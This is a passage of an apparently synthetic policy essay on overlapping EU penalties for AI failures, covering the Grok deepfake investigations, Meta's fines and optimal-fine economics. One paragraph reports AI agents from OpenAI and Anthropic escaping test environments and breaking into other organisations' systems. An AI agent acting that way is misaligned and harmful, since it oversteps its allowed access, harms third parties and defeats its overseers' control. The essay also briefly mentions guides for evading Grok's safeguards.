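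If a breach ends in January 2028 and a GDPR fine for the same facts becomes final in 2030, the AI Office could, under the draft, still have the power to impose its own fine in late 2037. In *bpost*, the two decisions were only 17 months apart.

Article 50 separately requires the two proceedings to be close in time, so the second fine could still breach it even if it met the ten-year deadline. In *Jóhannesson and Others v Iceland* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation where tax and criminal proceedings had lasted more than nine years in total but overlapped for only about one year. The authorities had also gathered and assessed the evidence largely independently.

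A longer limitation period can still help with coordination. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* may require an authority to wait for another's decision, and a strict five-year limit could force the AI Office to choose between consulting properly and keeping its power to fine. The time between the two decisions matters less if the investigations overlapped and the firm knew about both. The AI Office therefore has good reason to open its case while the other authority is still investigating.

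### The dispute over the DMA and competition law

Lawyers have already debated a closely related overlap, between the DMA and the general ban on abusing a dominant position. According to its preamble, the DMA protects a different legal interest from competition law. Since *bpost*, this claim can help to justify a second fine but is not enough on its own.

Marco Cappai and Giuseppe Colangelo are among the scholars who think the objectives of the DMA and Article 102 TFEU overlap, and who see a risk that enforcing both could infringe *ne bis in idem*. Peters and Kozak (2025) share this concern in *Double Jeopardy of Article 102 TFEU and the DMA*. Many of the DMA's duties grew out of competition cases, including its ban on gatekeepers ranking their own services above those of rivals.

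Suppose a gatekeeper's search engine uses an AI system that always ranks the company's own shops first. The Commission fines the company under the DMA, and a national competition authority then opens a case over the same rankings. The competition authority can argue that its case adds something, because it must prove a dominant position and harm to competition, whereas the Commission only had to prove that the gatekeeper broke a fixed rule. The company can answer that both cases have the same aim of keeping the market open to rivals, even though the two authorities must prove different things.

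Peters and Kozak look to better coordination through the European Competition Network, which links the Commission and the national competition authorities, as a solution. They cite Booking.com as a warning. Clauses in its contracts stopped hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere. In 2015, the French, Italian and Swedish authorities accepted a narrower version of these clauses, but Germany's authority banned that version too. Peters and Kozak also consider redistributing powers between the Commission and national authorities.

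The hiring-software company would have a harder time making the gatekeeper's argument, because selling an unsafe product and misusing health data are different wrongs. Its argument would be stronger if the AI Act case also focused on unfair treatment of applicants. Whether a second AI fine is upheld may therefore depend more on which duties the authorities choose to enforce than on which two laws are involved.

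## What has happened when one AI service faced several laws?

So far, no AI failure is known to have led to fines under two of the EU's digital laws. The closest case concerns Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X. The Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and French prosecutors are investigating the sexual images Grok made of real people.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users discovered that Grok would undress people in photos if asked. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed Grok and belonged to the same group as X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's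 X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that later investigations found the restrictions did not fully work.

Three authorities in the EU acted within seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Law | Target | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | X Corp, xAI, X.AI Holdings Corp, Elon Musk and former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino | Investigating judges have run the case since May |
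| 26 January | European Commission | DSA | X | Undecided |
| 16 February | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | X Internet Unlimited Company | Apparently still open |

The French case began before the scandal, in January 2025, with complaints that X had manipulated its algorithm, and prosecutors added the deepfakes a year later. They raided X's Paris offices on 3 February and asked Musk and Yaccarino to come for interviews on 20 April, but neither turned up, Euronews (2026) reports. In May, the prosecutors asked investigating judges to place both of them and the three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August, a Paris vice-prosecutor was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk*. X denies any wrongdoing, and Musk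 called the raid a "political attack".

The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also investigating whether X sent it the special report that the DSA requires before a launch with a critical impact on a platform's risks. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk.

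The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X's Irish company had a legal basis for processing people's photos, built data protection into the feature and carried out an impact assessment. The regulator leads the case for the whole EU and had already opened a separate inquiry in April 2025 into the use of public posts to train Grok.

Most of the known lawsuits are in the United States. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualised images of her. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI in February. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), the two states accuse Grok's designers of deliberately keeping safeguards weak to attract users. If EU authorities found the same, they could impose higher fines, because intent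 counts against a firm under the GDPR. An American judgment would not protect X from an EU fine, since Article 50 of the Charter covers only earlier decisions within the EU.

SpaceX estimated the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX's purchase of xAI may have raised the maximum GDPR fine, because that maximum depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, which could now include the company's.

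### The fine X has already received

In December 2025, just before the scandal, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for misleading users with its paid "verified" badges, keeping an inadequate database of advertisements and denying researchers access to public data. The fine had nothing to do with the Grok images, although some accounts of the scandal mention it.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted the measures that X proposed to end these breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still trying to have the fine overturned, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the case on X's side.

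So X has not yet had to pay anything in the EU for the Grok images. A fine on the shopping platform Temu gives a rough idea of what the DSA case could cost. Sarah K (2026) explains in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the Commission fined Temu €200 million in the first half of 2026 after finding that its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service. Leaving Grok out of a risk report looks at least as serious.

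### What the AI Act covered at the time

The AI Act provided little basis for action when the images spread. Sexual deepfakes were not on its list of banned practices, an image generator did not count as a high-risk system, and the duty to label deepfakes had not yet taken effect.

The Act already imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. From August 2025, developers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce serious risks, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice. But the Commission could not yet fine developers for breaching their duties under the Act.

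The ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026 and does not apply to images made before that date. It could apply to Grok if users can easily get round Grok's safeguards now. Clubic reported in June that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities were still available on Grok's website, and that guides to avoiding its restrictions were circulating.

An AI Act fine for images made after 2 December would concern a later period than the original scandal, so Article 50 would probably not prevent it unless the Commission's DSA decision also covered that period.

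Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, since the DSA already required X to deal with these risks. For X, the ban mostly adds another possible fine for a failure that was already punishable. But the ban also covers small "undressing" apps, which the DSA's strictest duties don't cover.

### Would fines for Grok punish the same facts?

The three EU cases overlap most on whether X examined what users might do with Grok before adding it. If it didn't, it probably lacked both the DSA's risk assessment and the GDPR's impact assessment. The DSA provisions at stake, listed in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), all concern assessing, reducing or reporting risks. The Irish authority could avoid most of the overlap by fining X for processing the photos without a legal basis.

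The French case overlaps with the Irish one too. Two of the nine suspected offences are collecting personal data unlawfully and processing it without proper security. Others, such as denial of crimes against humanity and complicity in the possession of child abuse images, have no counterpart in the Irish inquiry.

X may also find it hard to show that the authorities are punishing the same company. The Irish inquiry targets X Internet Unlimited Company, whereas the French prosecutors named three other companies in the group. *Volkswagen* did not decide whether a fine on one company in a group protects another from punishment. Under *Orsi and Baldetti*, Musk and Yaccarino could not rely on a fine imposed only on the companies to avoid punishment themselves.

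There is some evidence of coordination. The Commission is working closely with the Irish regulator responsible for the DSA, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. But this regulator is separate from the Data Protection Commission, so their work together is only weak evidence of coordination between the DSA and GDPR cases.

### Meta's "consent or pay" model

Meta's dispute over advertising has gone further than the Grok case and has led to fines under both the GDPR and the DMA. It shows how two laws can apply to one business practice, although it isn't about an AI failure as such.

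In January 2023, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €390 million, mainly because Meta had no valid legal basis for using people's data to choose which advertisements to show them on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had argued that the advertising was part of its contract with users. It then relied instead on its own "legitimate interests", and in October 2023 the European Data Protection Board told the Irish authority to ban using the data on that basis as well.

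Meta responded in November 2023 by letting users either consent to personalised advertising or pay a monthly fee, initially at least €9.99, for a version without advertisements.

This choice raised a problem under the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to offer people who refuse consent an equivalent service that uses less of their data. The Commission opened a case in March 2024 and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. The fine covered March to November 2024, after which Meta added a free version with less personalised advertisements. Meta appealed.

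The same two options may also have breached the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board concluded in April 2024 that in most cases large platforms could not obtain valid consent this way. But no data protection authority appears to have fined Meta for it. The €390 million fine was for Meta's earlier reliance on contracts, so the two fines concerned different conduct in different years. When the Commission announced the DMA fine, it cited the gravity and length of the breach as reasons for the amount and did not mention any reduction for the GDPR fine.

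The Commission had also threatened daily penalties if Meta did not comply. In December 2025 it welcomed Meta's promise to let users choose, from January 2026, between fully personalised advertisements and ones based on less data.

The largest sum so far came from a civil claim. In November 2025, a Madrid court ordered Meta to pay €479 million to Spanish news publishers, because its GDPR breach had given it an unfair advantage in selling advertisements. The award covered much the same conduct as the Irish fine, which did not reduce the damages. Meta said it would appeal.

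| Law | Conduct | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Using data for advertising without a valid legal basis | €390 million |
| DMA | Offering only consent or payment | €200 million |
| Spanish unfair competition law | Gaining an advantage over publishers through the GDPR breach | €479 million |

The total of €1.07 billion is about 0.7% of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, and appeals could still reduce it. The DMA fine alone was about 0.13% of revenue, compared with a ceiling of 10%.

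### OpenAI under three laws

OpenAI already had to comply with the GDPR and the AI Act when the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA in August 2026. The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. Designated services have four months to prepare, so these duties apply to ChatGPT from December 2026.

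OpenAI must now assess the systemic risks of its most capable models under the AI Act and those of ChatGPT as a service under the DSA. If ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable teenagers to harm themselves, the Commission might find that OpenAI had failed to evaluate the model under the first law and to reduce the service's risks under the second. If ChatGPT had also used health details from those conversations without a legal basis, a data protection authority could bring a third case under the GDPR. Italy's authority already fined OpenAI €15 million under the GDPR in December 2024 over ChatGPT's handling of personal data. OpenAI said it would appeal.

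The first AI Act case against OpenAI may be much narrower. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission had confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

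The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach over internal research, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

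Even if the Commission opens these cases, other laws may add little to them, so a company subject to three laws will not necessarily face three fines for one incident. OpenAI's agents were under test, not part of the ChatGPT service, and the DSA's strictest duties did not yet apply to ChatGPT. Anthropic has no comparable DSA exposure for its tests either. The GDPR would matter if the agents gained access to personal data in the EU, and the Commission has asked whether they attacked any organisations based there.

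### How long the cases take

The first authority to open a case is not always the first to finish it, and the gaps between decisions can be long.

| Case | Start | Latest major step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's legal basis for advertising, GDPR | Complaints in May 2018 | Fine in January 2023 | 4 years 7 months |
| Meta's consent-or-pay model, DMA | March 2024 | Fine in April 2025 | 1 year 1 month |
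| X's badges, advertisements and data access, DSA | December 2023 | Fine in December 2025 | 2 years |
| Meta's scam advertisements, DSA | April 2024 | Preliminary findings in December 2026 | 2 years 7 months |

The last case suggests that a decision on Grok may not come quickly. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta can still inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. At the same pace, X would not receive even preliminary findings until the second half of 2028, although the Commission may prioritise its case because it involves child abuse images.

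No authority is known to have reduced any of these penalties because of a fine under another law. But these cases are weak evidence of whether authorities would give such a reduction when they should, because Meta's two fines punished different conduct and X's only fine came before the Grok cases began. The *bpost* case, in which Belgium's competition authority took an earlier postal fine into account, is a better example of how a reduction can work.

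Grok may be the first real test, and the total could depend on which decision comes first. The DSA fine seems more likely to come first, because large GDPR cases take a long time. That order would help X less, because the GDPR, unlike the DSA's preamble, contains no instruction to take earlier fines under other laws into account.

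## How large should the total penalty be?

Under a simple benchmark from economic theory, a firm should expect to pay an amount equal to the harm its failures cause other people. If it expects to pay less, the penalties deter too little, and if it expects to pay more, they may deter too much.

### Breaking the law as a business decision

Gary Becker laid the modern foundations of this theory in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. A firm deciding whether to skip a €200,000 bias audit would compare that saving with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the penalty is €1 million and the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is €100,000, so the firm saves money by skipping the audit. At a 30% chance, the expected penalty rises to €300,000 and the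 audit is cheaper.

Becker looked for the policy that minimises society's total loss, not one that stops every offence. That loss is the harm to victims, minus the offenders' gains, plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders. If catching offenders cost nothing and none escaped, the best fine would equal the harm. A firm would then commit an offence only if it gained more than everyone else lost.

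Becker used agreements that restrict competition as an example. A fine equal to the harm makes such an agreement unprofitable if it does more harm than good, so the firms abandon it. Otherwise, they pay the fine and carry on. The authority has to measure the harm, but it doesn't need to know in advance whether the harm exceeds the good.

If the harm always exceeds the offender's gain, the fine only has to be high enough to stop the conduct. EU legislators have in effect judged that harm always exceeds gain for AI tools that undress people in photos, but not for CV-ranking software, which can be useful when it works properly.

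Becker also argued that fines should depend on the harm, not the offender's income. He disagreed with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted fines to depend on the offender's wealth, and the EU's turnover-based ceilings are closer to Bentham's view. On Becker's theory, a group with €20 billion of turnover and a company with €200 million should pay the same fine for the same harm if they are equally likely to be caught, because saving €4 million is worth €4 million to both. The EU's approach may be closer to Becker's in practice, since turnover only sets the ceiling and a large group's AI system often affects more people.

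### Dividing the harm by the chance of paying

Becker mentioned in a footnote that fines should exceed the harm if some offenders escape. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the exact rule. If *h* is the harm and *p* is the chance that the firm has to pay, the best fine *F* is:

*F* = *h* / *p*

The expected fine, *p* × *F*, then equals the harm, *h*. In their example, an act causes $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch 25% of offenders. The best fine is $4,000, because a 25% chance of paying $4,000 has an expected cost of $1,000.

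For an AI failure, *p* has to cover every step between the breach and the payment. An authority must discover the failure, decide to act, prove its case and win any appeal. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the firm pays 24% of the time, and the best fine is about four times the harm.

Punishing a firm also costs the state money, and Polinsky and Shavell would add this cost to the fine. If imposing the fine costs $500, their $4,000 fine becomes $4,500. This cost can rise when several authorities work on the same failure. The AI Office can charge a firm separately for its enforcement work. If it does, the fine should not include that cost again.

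Under this rule, regulators can also save money on enforcement by setting higher fines and catching fewer offenders. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection has the same expected cost as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance, but needs fewer inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell show that if offenders care only about the average cost, the cheapest policy is the highest possible fine with a low chance of detection. The expected fine should even be slightly below the harm, because catching the last few offenders costs more than it is worth. If offenders dislike risk, very large and rare fines are less attractive as a policy, since they impose a heavy burden on the few who are caught.

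### Why damages should reduce the fine

A firm that compensates its victims is already paying for part of the harm, so the fine only needs to cover the rest:

*F* = (*h* − expected damages) / *p*

If a failure causes €100 million of harm and has a 25% chance of leading to a fine, the best fine is €400 million when the firm pays no damages. It falls to €340 million if the firm also expects to pay €15 million in damages. If every victim were certain to recover the full loss, no fine would be needed for deterrence. If an authority still set the fine at €400 million in that case, the firm would expect to pay €200 million in total, twice the harm.

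Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, reaches a similar conclusion about taxes on risky activities. He argues that the law should use liability fully, because the state then doesn't have to estimate the harm in advance, and use a tax only to make up for harm that victims might not sue over. The same reasoning applies to fines if their purpose is also to make the firm take account of the harm.

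Courts could instead make up for missing lawsuits by raising the damages. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies damages above the harm only if the firm has a significant chance of escaping liability. The Court of Justice has ruled out such damages for GDPR claims, so fines have to make up the difference. In the hiring example, the applicants who don't sue leave €4.9 million of distress uncompensated, so the expected fine should equal that amount. If the chance of a fine is 20%, the fine should be €24.5 million.

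### Adding up several laws

When several laws apply, the expected total *E* is the sum of each penalty multiplied by its own chance, plus the expected damages:

*E* = *p*₁*F*₁ + *p*₂*F*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*F*ₙ + expected damages

Each *F* is the amount the firm would pay after any set-off for an earlier fine. The sum is correct even if one case makes another more likely, as long as each *p* reflects this.

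A precaution makes a failure less likely. If it lowers the risk from *r*₀ to *r*₁ and costs *c*, the firm buys it when:

(*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *E* > *c*

Society should want the precaution when (*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *h* > *c*. The two conditions are identical if *E* equals *h*, so the expected total penalty should equal the harm.

For example, a very large social network might be about to launch an AI image generator with a 10% risk of a failure that would cause €100 million of harm. Filters costing €4 million would cut the risk to 4%. That would prevent €6 million of expected harm, so the filters are worth buying. But the network will buy them only if 6% of *E* exceeds €4 million, so *E* must be above €66.7 million.

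| Penalty after a failure | Amount | Chance of paying | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act fine | €100 million | 20% | €20 million |
| GDPR fine | €80 million | 30% | €24 million |
| DSA fine | €100 million | 20% | €20 million |
| All fines | €280 million | | €64 million |
| Damages | €50 million | 30% | €15 million |
| Total | €330 million | | €79 million |

The three fines alone are not enough to make the network buy the filters. With *E* at €64 million, the filters would save it €3.84 million but cost €4 million. Damages raise *E* to €79 million and the saving to €4.74 million, so the network buys them. Without the DSA fine, *E* would fall to €59 million and the network would again not buy them. The penalties could add up to more than three times the harm, but the network must face nearly all of them to make the right decision.

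Stacked penalties can also be too large. Suppose the network could spend another €8 million on human checks that cut the risk from 4% to 1%. The checks would prevent only €3 million of expected harm, so they are not worth buying. The network would buy them only if *E* exceeded €267 million.

Any *E* between €66.7 million and €267 million therefore leads to the right decision on both measures. This range is wide because the network has only two options. If the filters cost €5 million, they would still be worth buying, but the network would skip them if *E* were €79 million. Only an *E* of €100 million leads to the right decision whatever the precaution costs.

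Raising the AI Act fine from €100 million to €205 million would increase *E* from €79 million to €100 million, as would raising the chance of that fine from 20% to 41%. The network would respond the same way to either change, but a higher fine, if the ceiling allows it, costs the state less than hiring more inspectors.

The total penalty can be far too high if each authority follows the Polinsky–Shavell rule without considering the others. Each would divide the whole €100 million of harm by its own chance of success. The AI Act and DSA authorities would then each impose €500 million, and the data protection authority €333 million. Each fine would have an expected cost of €100 million, so *E* would be €300 million even before damages, enough to make the network buy the wasteful checks. To avoid this, each authority would have to charge only for its own share of the harm or allow for the others'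 expected fines.

### When one authority tells the others

The chances in the table are as important as the amounts, and authorities can change them by sharing information. Suppose three authorities each have an independent 20% chance of discovering a breach. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so at least one finds it 49% of the time.

If the authorities don't share information, the firm faces a 20% chance of each penalty. If whichever authority finds the breach tells the other two, and all three then impose a fine, the chance of each penalty rises to 49%. Sharing therefore makes each penalty 2.4 times as likely, even with no new inspectors, and raises the expected cost of three €100 million fines from €60 million to €146 million. To keep the expected cost at €100 million, the authorities should set each fine at €167 million if they don't share information and €68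 million if they do.

In the social network example, the three authorities have a 20%, 30% and 20% chance of finding the breach, so at least one finds it 55% of the time. Sharing would raise the expected fines from €64 million to about €155 million. The network would then buy the filters even if nobody sued.

The effect is much weaker if the authorities usually learn about failures from the same source. Three authorities acted on the Grok images within seven weeks because the scandal was public, so a tip from one to another would have added little. Sharing matters more for failures that are hard to see from outside, such as a hiring tool that marks down disabled applicants. Sharing also helps less if the authorities can't use each other's evidence, for example because the firm refuses to let them use information from an AI Act case in a DSA case.

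Polinsky and Shavell consider the case where one official can detect several kinds of offence, such as a police officer beside a road who may notice both littering and speeding. They conclude that fines should then rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts. An AI inspection is similar, since an inspector who asks for training data to check for bias may also discover that the company had no right to use it.

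### Paying for the breach or for the failure

The formula for *E* assumes that the network pays whenever its generator fails, whether or not it bought the filters. But many EU fines apply only when a firm breaches its duties, so a firm that has met them owes no fine, even if something still goes wrong.

This makes fines a stronger deterrent. If buying the filters is enough to comply with all three laws, the network can spend €4 million to avoid the whole 10% risk of €64 million in expected fines, an average of €6.4 million. It therefore buys them even without the threat of damages. For fines of this kind, *E* only has to exceed €40 million.

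Polinsky and Shavell show that very high fines then need not cause over-deterrence, because a firm can avoid them by complying. In their example, a precaution costs $700 and prevents $1,000 of harm. A 25% chance of a $4,000 fine makes the firm take the precaution, and so would the same chance of any higher fine. This result assumes that the law requires only worthwhile precautions and that the firm knows what the law requires. If the law demanded the €8 million human checks, a high enough fine would make the network pay for those too. For fines of this kind, an overly strict duty can therefore do more damage than an overly large fine.

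Authorities can also punish a missing precaution before anyone is hurt. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a poor tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm, so using it causes $1 million of expected harm. An expected penalty of $1 million for using the tank deters the company as much as an expected penalty of $10 million after a spill, and the company is more likely to be able to pay the smaller amount. Launching the image generator without filters causes €6 million of extra expected harm. If authorities had a 20% chance of discovering the missing filters, whether or not the generator failed, a single €30 million fine would be enough.

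Fines that depend on a breach don't make a compliant network pay for the harm it still causes. Even with filters, the generator has a 4% risk of failure and causes €4 million of expected harm. If the network pays nothing for this, the price of its service doesn't reflect the harm, and people use the service too much. Liability without fault makes the firm pay even when it has taken sensible precautions. The Product Liability Directive does this only in part, because it requires a defect and leaves out many kinds of harm.

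### Why regulation and liability can work better together

Damages and regulation have different weaknesses, which is one reason to use both. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) compares a firm that may have to pay damages with one that must meet a safety standard.

The firm in his model knows how much harm it could cause, but it may never be sued, and it can't pay more than it owns. It chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus its expected liability, which is the chance of an accident times the chance of a lawsuit times either the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the full expected harm. Liability alone therefore leads to too little care if some victims don't sue or the firm can't pay for all the harm.

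A regulator can require more care directly, but it doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set one standard for all of them based on the average harm. This makes the safest firms spend too much on care and lets the most dangerous ones spend too little.

Combining a regulatory standard with liability for damages can reduce both problems. The standard makes every firm take some care, and the threat of damages makes the more dangerous firms do more than the standard requires. The regulator can then lower the standard, which spares the safest firms some needless expense.

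The 1983 working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives an example in which an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires firms to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what happens when liability is also available.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard if used with liability |
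|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first case, liability works so well that the standard affects only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. In the last case, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, so adding it to the standard brings no benefit. If every victim sued and every firm could pay in full, liability alone would be best.

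Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms don't. Regulation becomes more useful if firms underestimate the danger, while liability alone may make them careful enough if they overestimate it. An AI developer usually knows its own system better than an authority does, but an authority that receives incident reports from many companies may notice a danger that no single company has seen.

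Shavell suggests in a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious dangers to health or the environment call for direct regulation. AI failures can resemble either. A patient injured by a medical chatbot may know whom to sue, but thousands of rejected applicants may not know that software ranked them.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a different reason for using both liability and regulation. In their model, the firm can pay damages and its victims sue, but the firm doesn't know how much care a court will consider enough. According to the 1987 working paper by Kolstad and colleagues, this uncertainty can lead the firm to take too little care or too much. Adding a minimum standard helps if the firm takes too little care, but makes matters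 worse if it already takes too much. When liability and a standard are both useful, the standard should normally be below the ideal level of care, because the threat of damages already pushes the firm above the minimum.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), commenting on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that this argument needs one more assumption, which they consider mild. The argument also concerns negligence, so it fits national negligence claims better than those under the Product Liability Directive. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds that both liability and safety regulation may be needed when money can't fully compensate victims, for example after a death.

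These models support having both safety duties and damages, but they offer less guidance on how many authorities should impose fines. In *Punish Once or Punish Twice*, Garoupa and Gomez-Pomar (2000) study a regulator and a criminal court that can punish the same conduct. They find that a penalty from the regulator alone is generally more effective. The published version gives three possible reasons for adding the court: the regulator may fail to do its job properly, make mistakes, or collude with the offender. A second digital regulator could provide a similar safeguard, but this argument is weaker when the Commission enforces both laws.

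### Which company should face the penalty?

*E* has to be calculated separately for each company. If the social network bought its image generator from another developer, a fine on the network would affect the developer only through their contract or the price of the model. Polinsky and Shavell explain that if two parties can shift a fine between them by contract and both can pay it, it doesn't matter which one the authority fines.

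This may work less well for AI models that many companies share. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Safety accidents cost those firms money but affect the developer only through the fees it can charge. The developer may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer language model. In Tsoy's analysis, minimum safety rules raise this spending, but strict ones reduce profits and may drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes.

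Competition can also make a precaution more expensive for a firm than for society. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019) argue that a company may underinvest in safety if caution would lose it the advantage of being first, though they accept that this advantage doesn't always exist. Suppose the filters delay the network's launch by a month, and the network loses €3 million of profit to a rival whose product is just as good and no more dangerous. The filters now cost the network €7 million but still cost society only about €4 million. The network will buy them only if *E* exceeds €117 million, which is more than the harm.

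### What the theory assumes

The calculation assumes that authorities can measure harm. Medical bills are easy to add up, but the harm from unfair rejection or lost privacy is hard to measure. In the image generator example, the filters are worth buying only if a failure causes more than €66.7 million of harm. If the true harm were €60 million, an *E* of €79 million would make the network buy filters that cost more than the harm they prevent.

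Becker conceded that authorities would make serious mistakes in measuring harm, but pointed out that civil courts face the same difficulty and still function. Polinsky and Shavell argue that basing the penalty on the firm's gain instead is usually worse, though it might look easier. Suppose a firm causes $10,000 of harm by skipping a $1,000 precaution. If the court bases the penalty on the firm's gain and estimates that at only $900, the firm is still $100 better off. A penalty based on harm would deter the firm even if the court underestimated the harm at $9,000.

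The theory also assumes that the firm can pay. A company with €60 million of assets can't lose more than €60 million, so no fine can raise its *E* to the €66.7 million needed for the filters.

Finally, the managers must know the risks and act on them in the company's interest. If the network's managers think each penalty is half as likely as it really is, they will act as if *E* were €39.5 million and skip the filters. If they care more about this year's profit than about a fine in five years, they may skip the filters even if they know the true chances.

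## When do stacked penalties deter too much?

Stacked penalties can make firms overspend on precautions or withdraw useful products if the duties are unclear or too strict, or if several authorities penalize the same harm. If a duty is clear and worth meeting, the total penalty matters much less, because a firm that complies doesn't pay it.

### Large fines for breaking a clear rule

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a firm that can release a pollutant or pay to take it to a waste site. Suppose the pollution would cause €1 million of harm and transport would cost €1.5 million. If the law fines every polluter, a €2 million fine makes this firm spend €1.5 million to prevent €1 million of harm. If the law fines only firms that could have avoided the pollution for less than €1 million, this firm owes nothing and rightly releases the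 pollutant, however large the fine is. A firm with transport costs of €600,000 rightly pays for transport if the fine is above €600,000.

The AI Act requires chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to a machine. If the notice costs €5,000, a provider will add it whether the possible fines come to €1 million or €50 million.

The larger danger is an overly strict duty, which legislators can avoid only if they know firms' costs as well as the harm. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, where developers race to build an AI system and can go faster by skipping safety steps. If skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the developers as a group do better without the steps when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Below that level, punishing everyone who skips them lowers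 total welfare.

In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so the 33% figure doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. If disasters also harmed the public, the threshold would be much lower. Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to make binding safety commitments, and punishing only those who break them. This avoids having to estimate each project's risk in advance, but a developer that makes no commitment can still endanger other people.

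### When a firm can't tell where the line is

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, study firms that know only how likely a court is to find their precautions inadequate. The chance of escaping punishment encourages these firms to take too little care. But each extra precaution also makes a firm less likely to pay anything at all, which encourages too much care.

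Suppose the hiring-software company can run one, two or three rounds of bias tests, and nobody knows how many the authorities will consider enough.

| Rounds of tests | Cost of tests | Expected harm to applicants | Cost plus harm | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | €200,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,200,000 | 60% |
| Two | €400,000 | €600,000 | €1,000,000 | 30% |
| Three | €600,000 | €500,000 | €1,100,000 | 10% |

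Two rounds are best for society. The second and third rounds each cost the company €200,000. The second lowers the chance of a fine by 30 percentage points, so the company runs it if the fine is above €667,000. The third lowers the chance by another 20 points, so the company runs it if the fine is above €1 million. A fine of €900,000 therefore leads the company to run two rounds, which is the right number. If a second authority adds another €900,000 fine with the same chances, the total rises to €1.8 million, and the company also runs the third round, spending €200,000 to prevent only €100,000 of harm.

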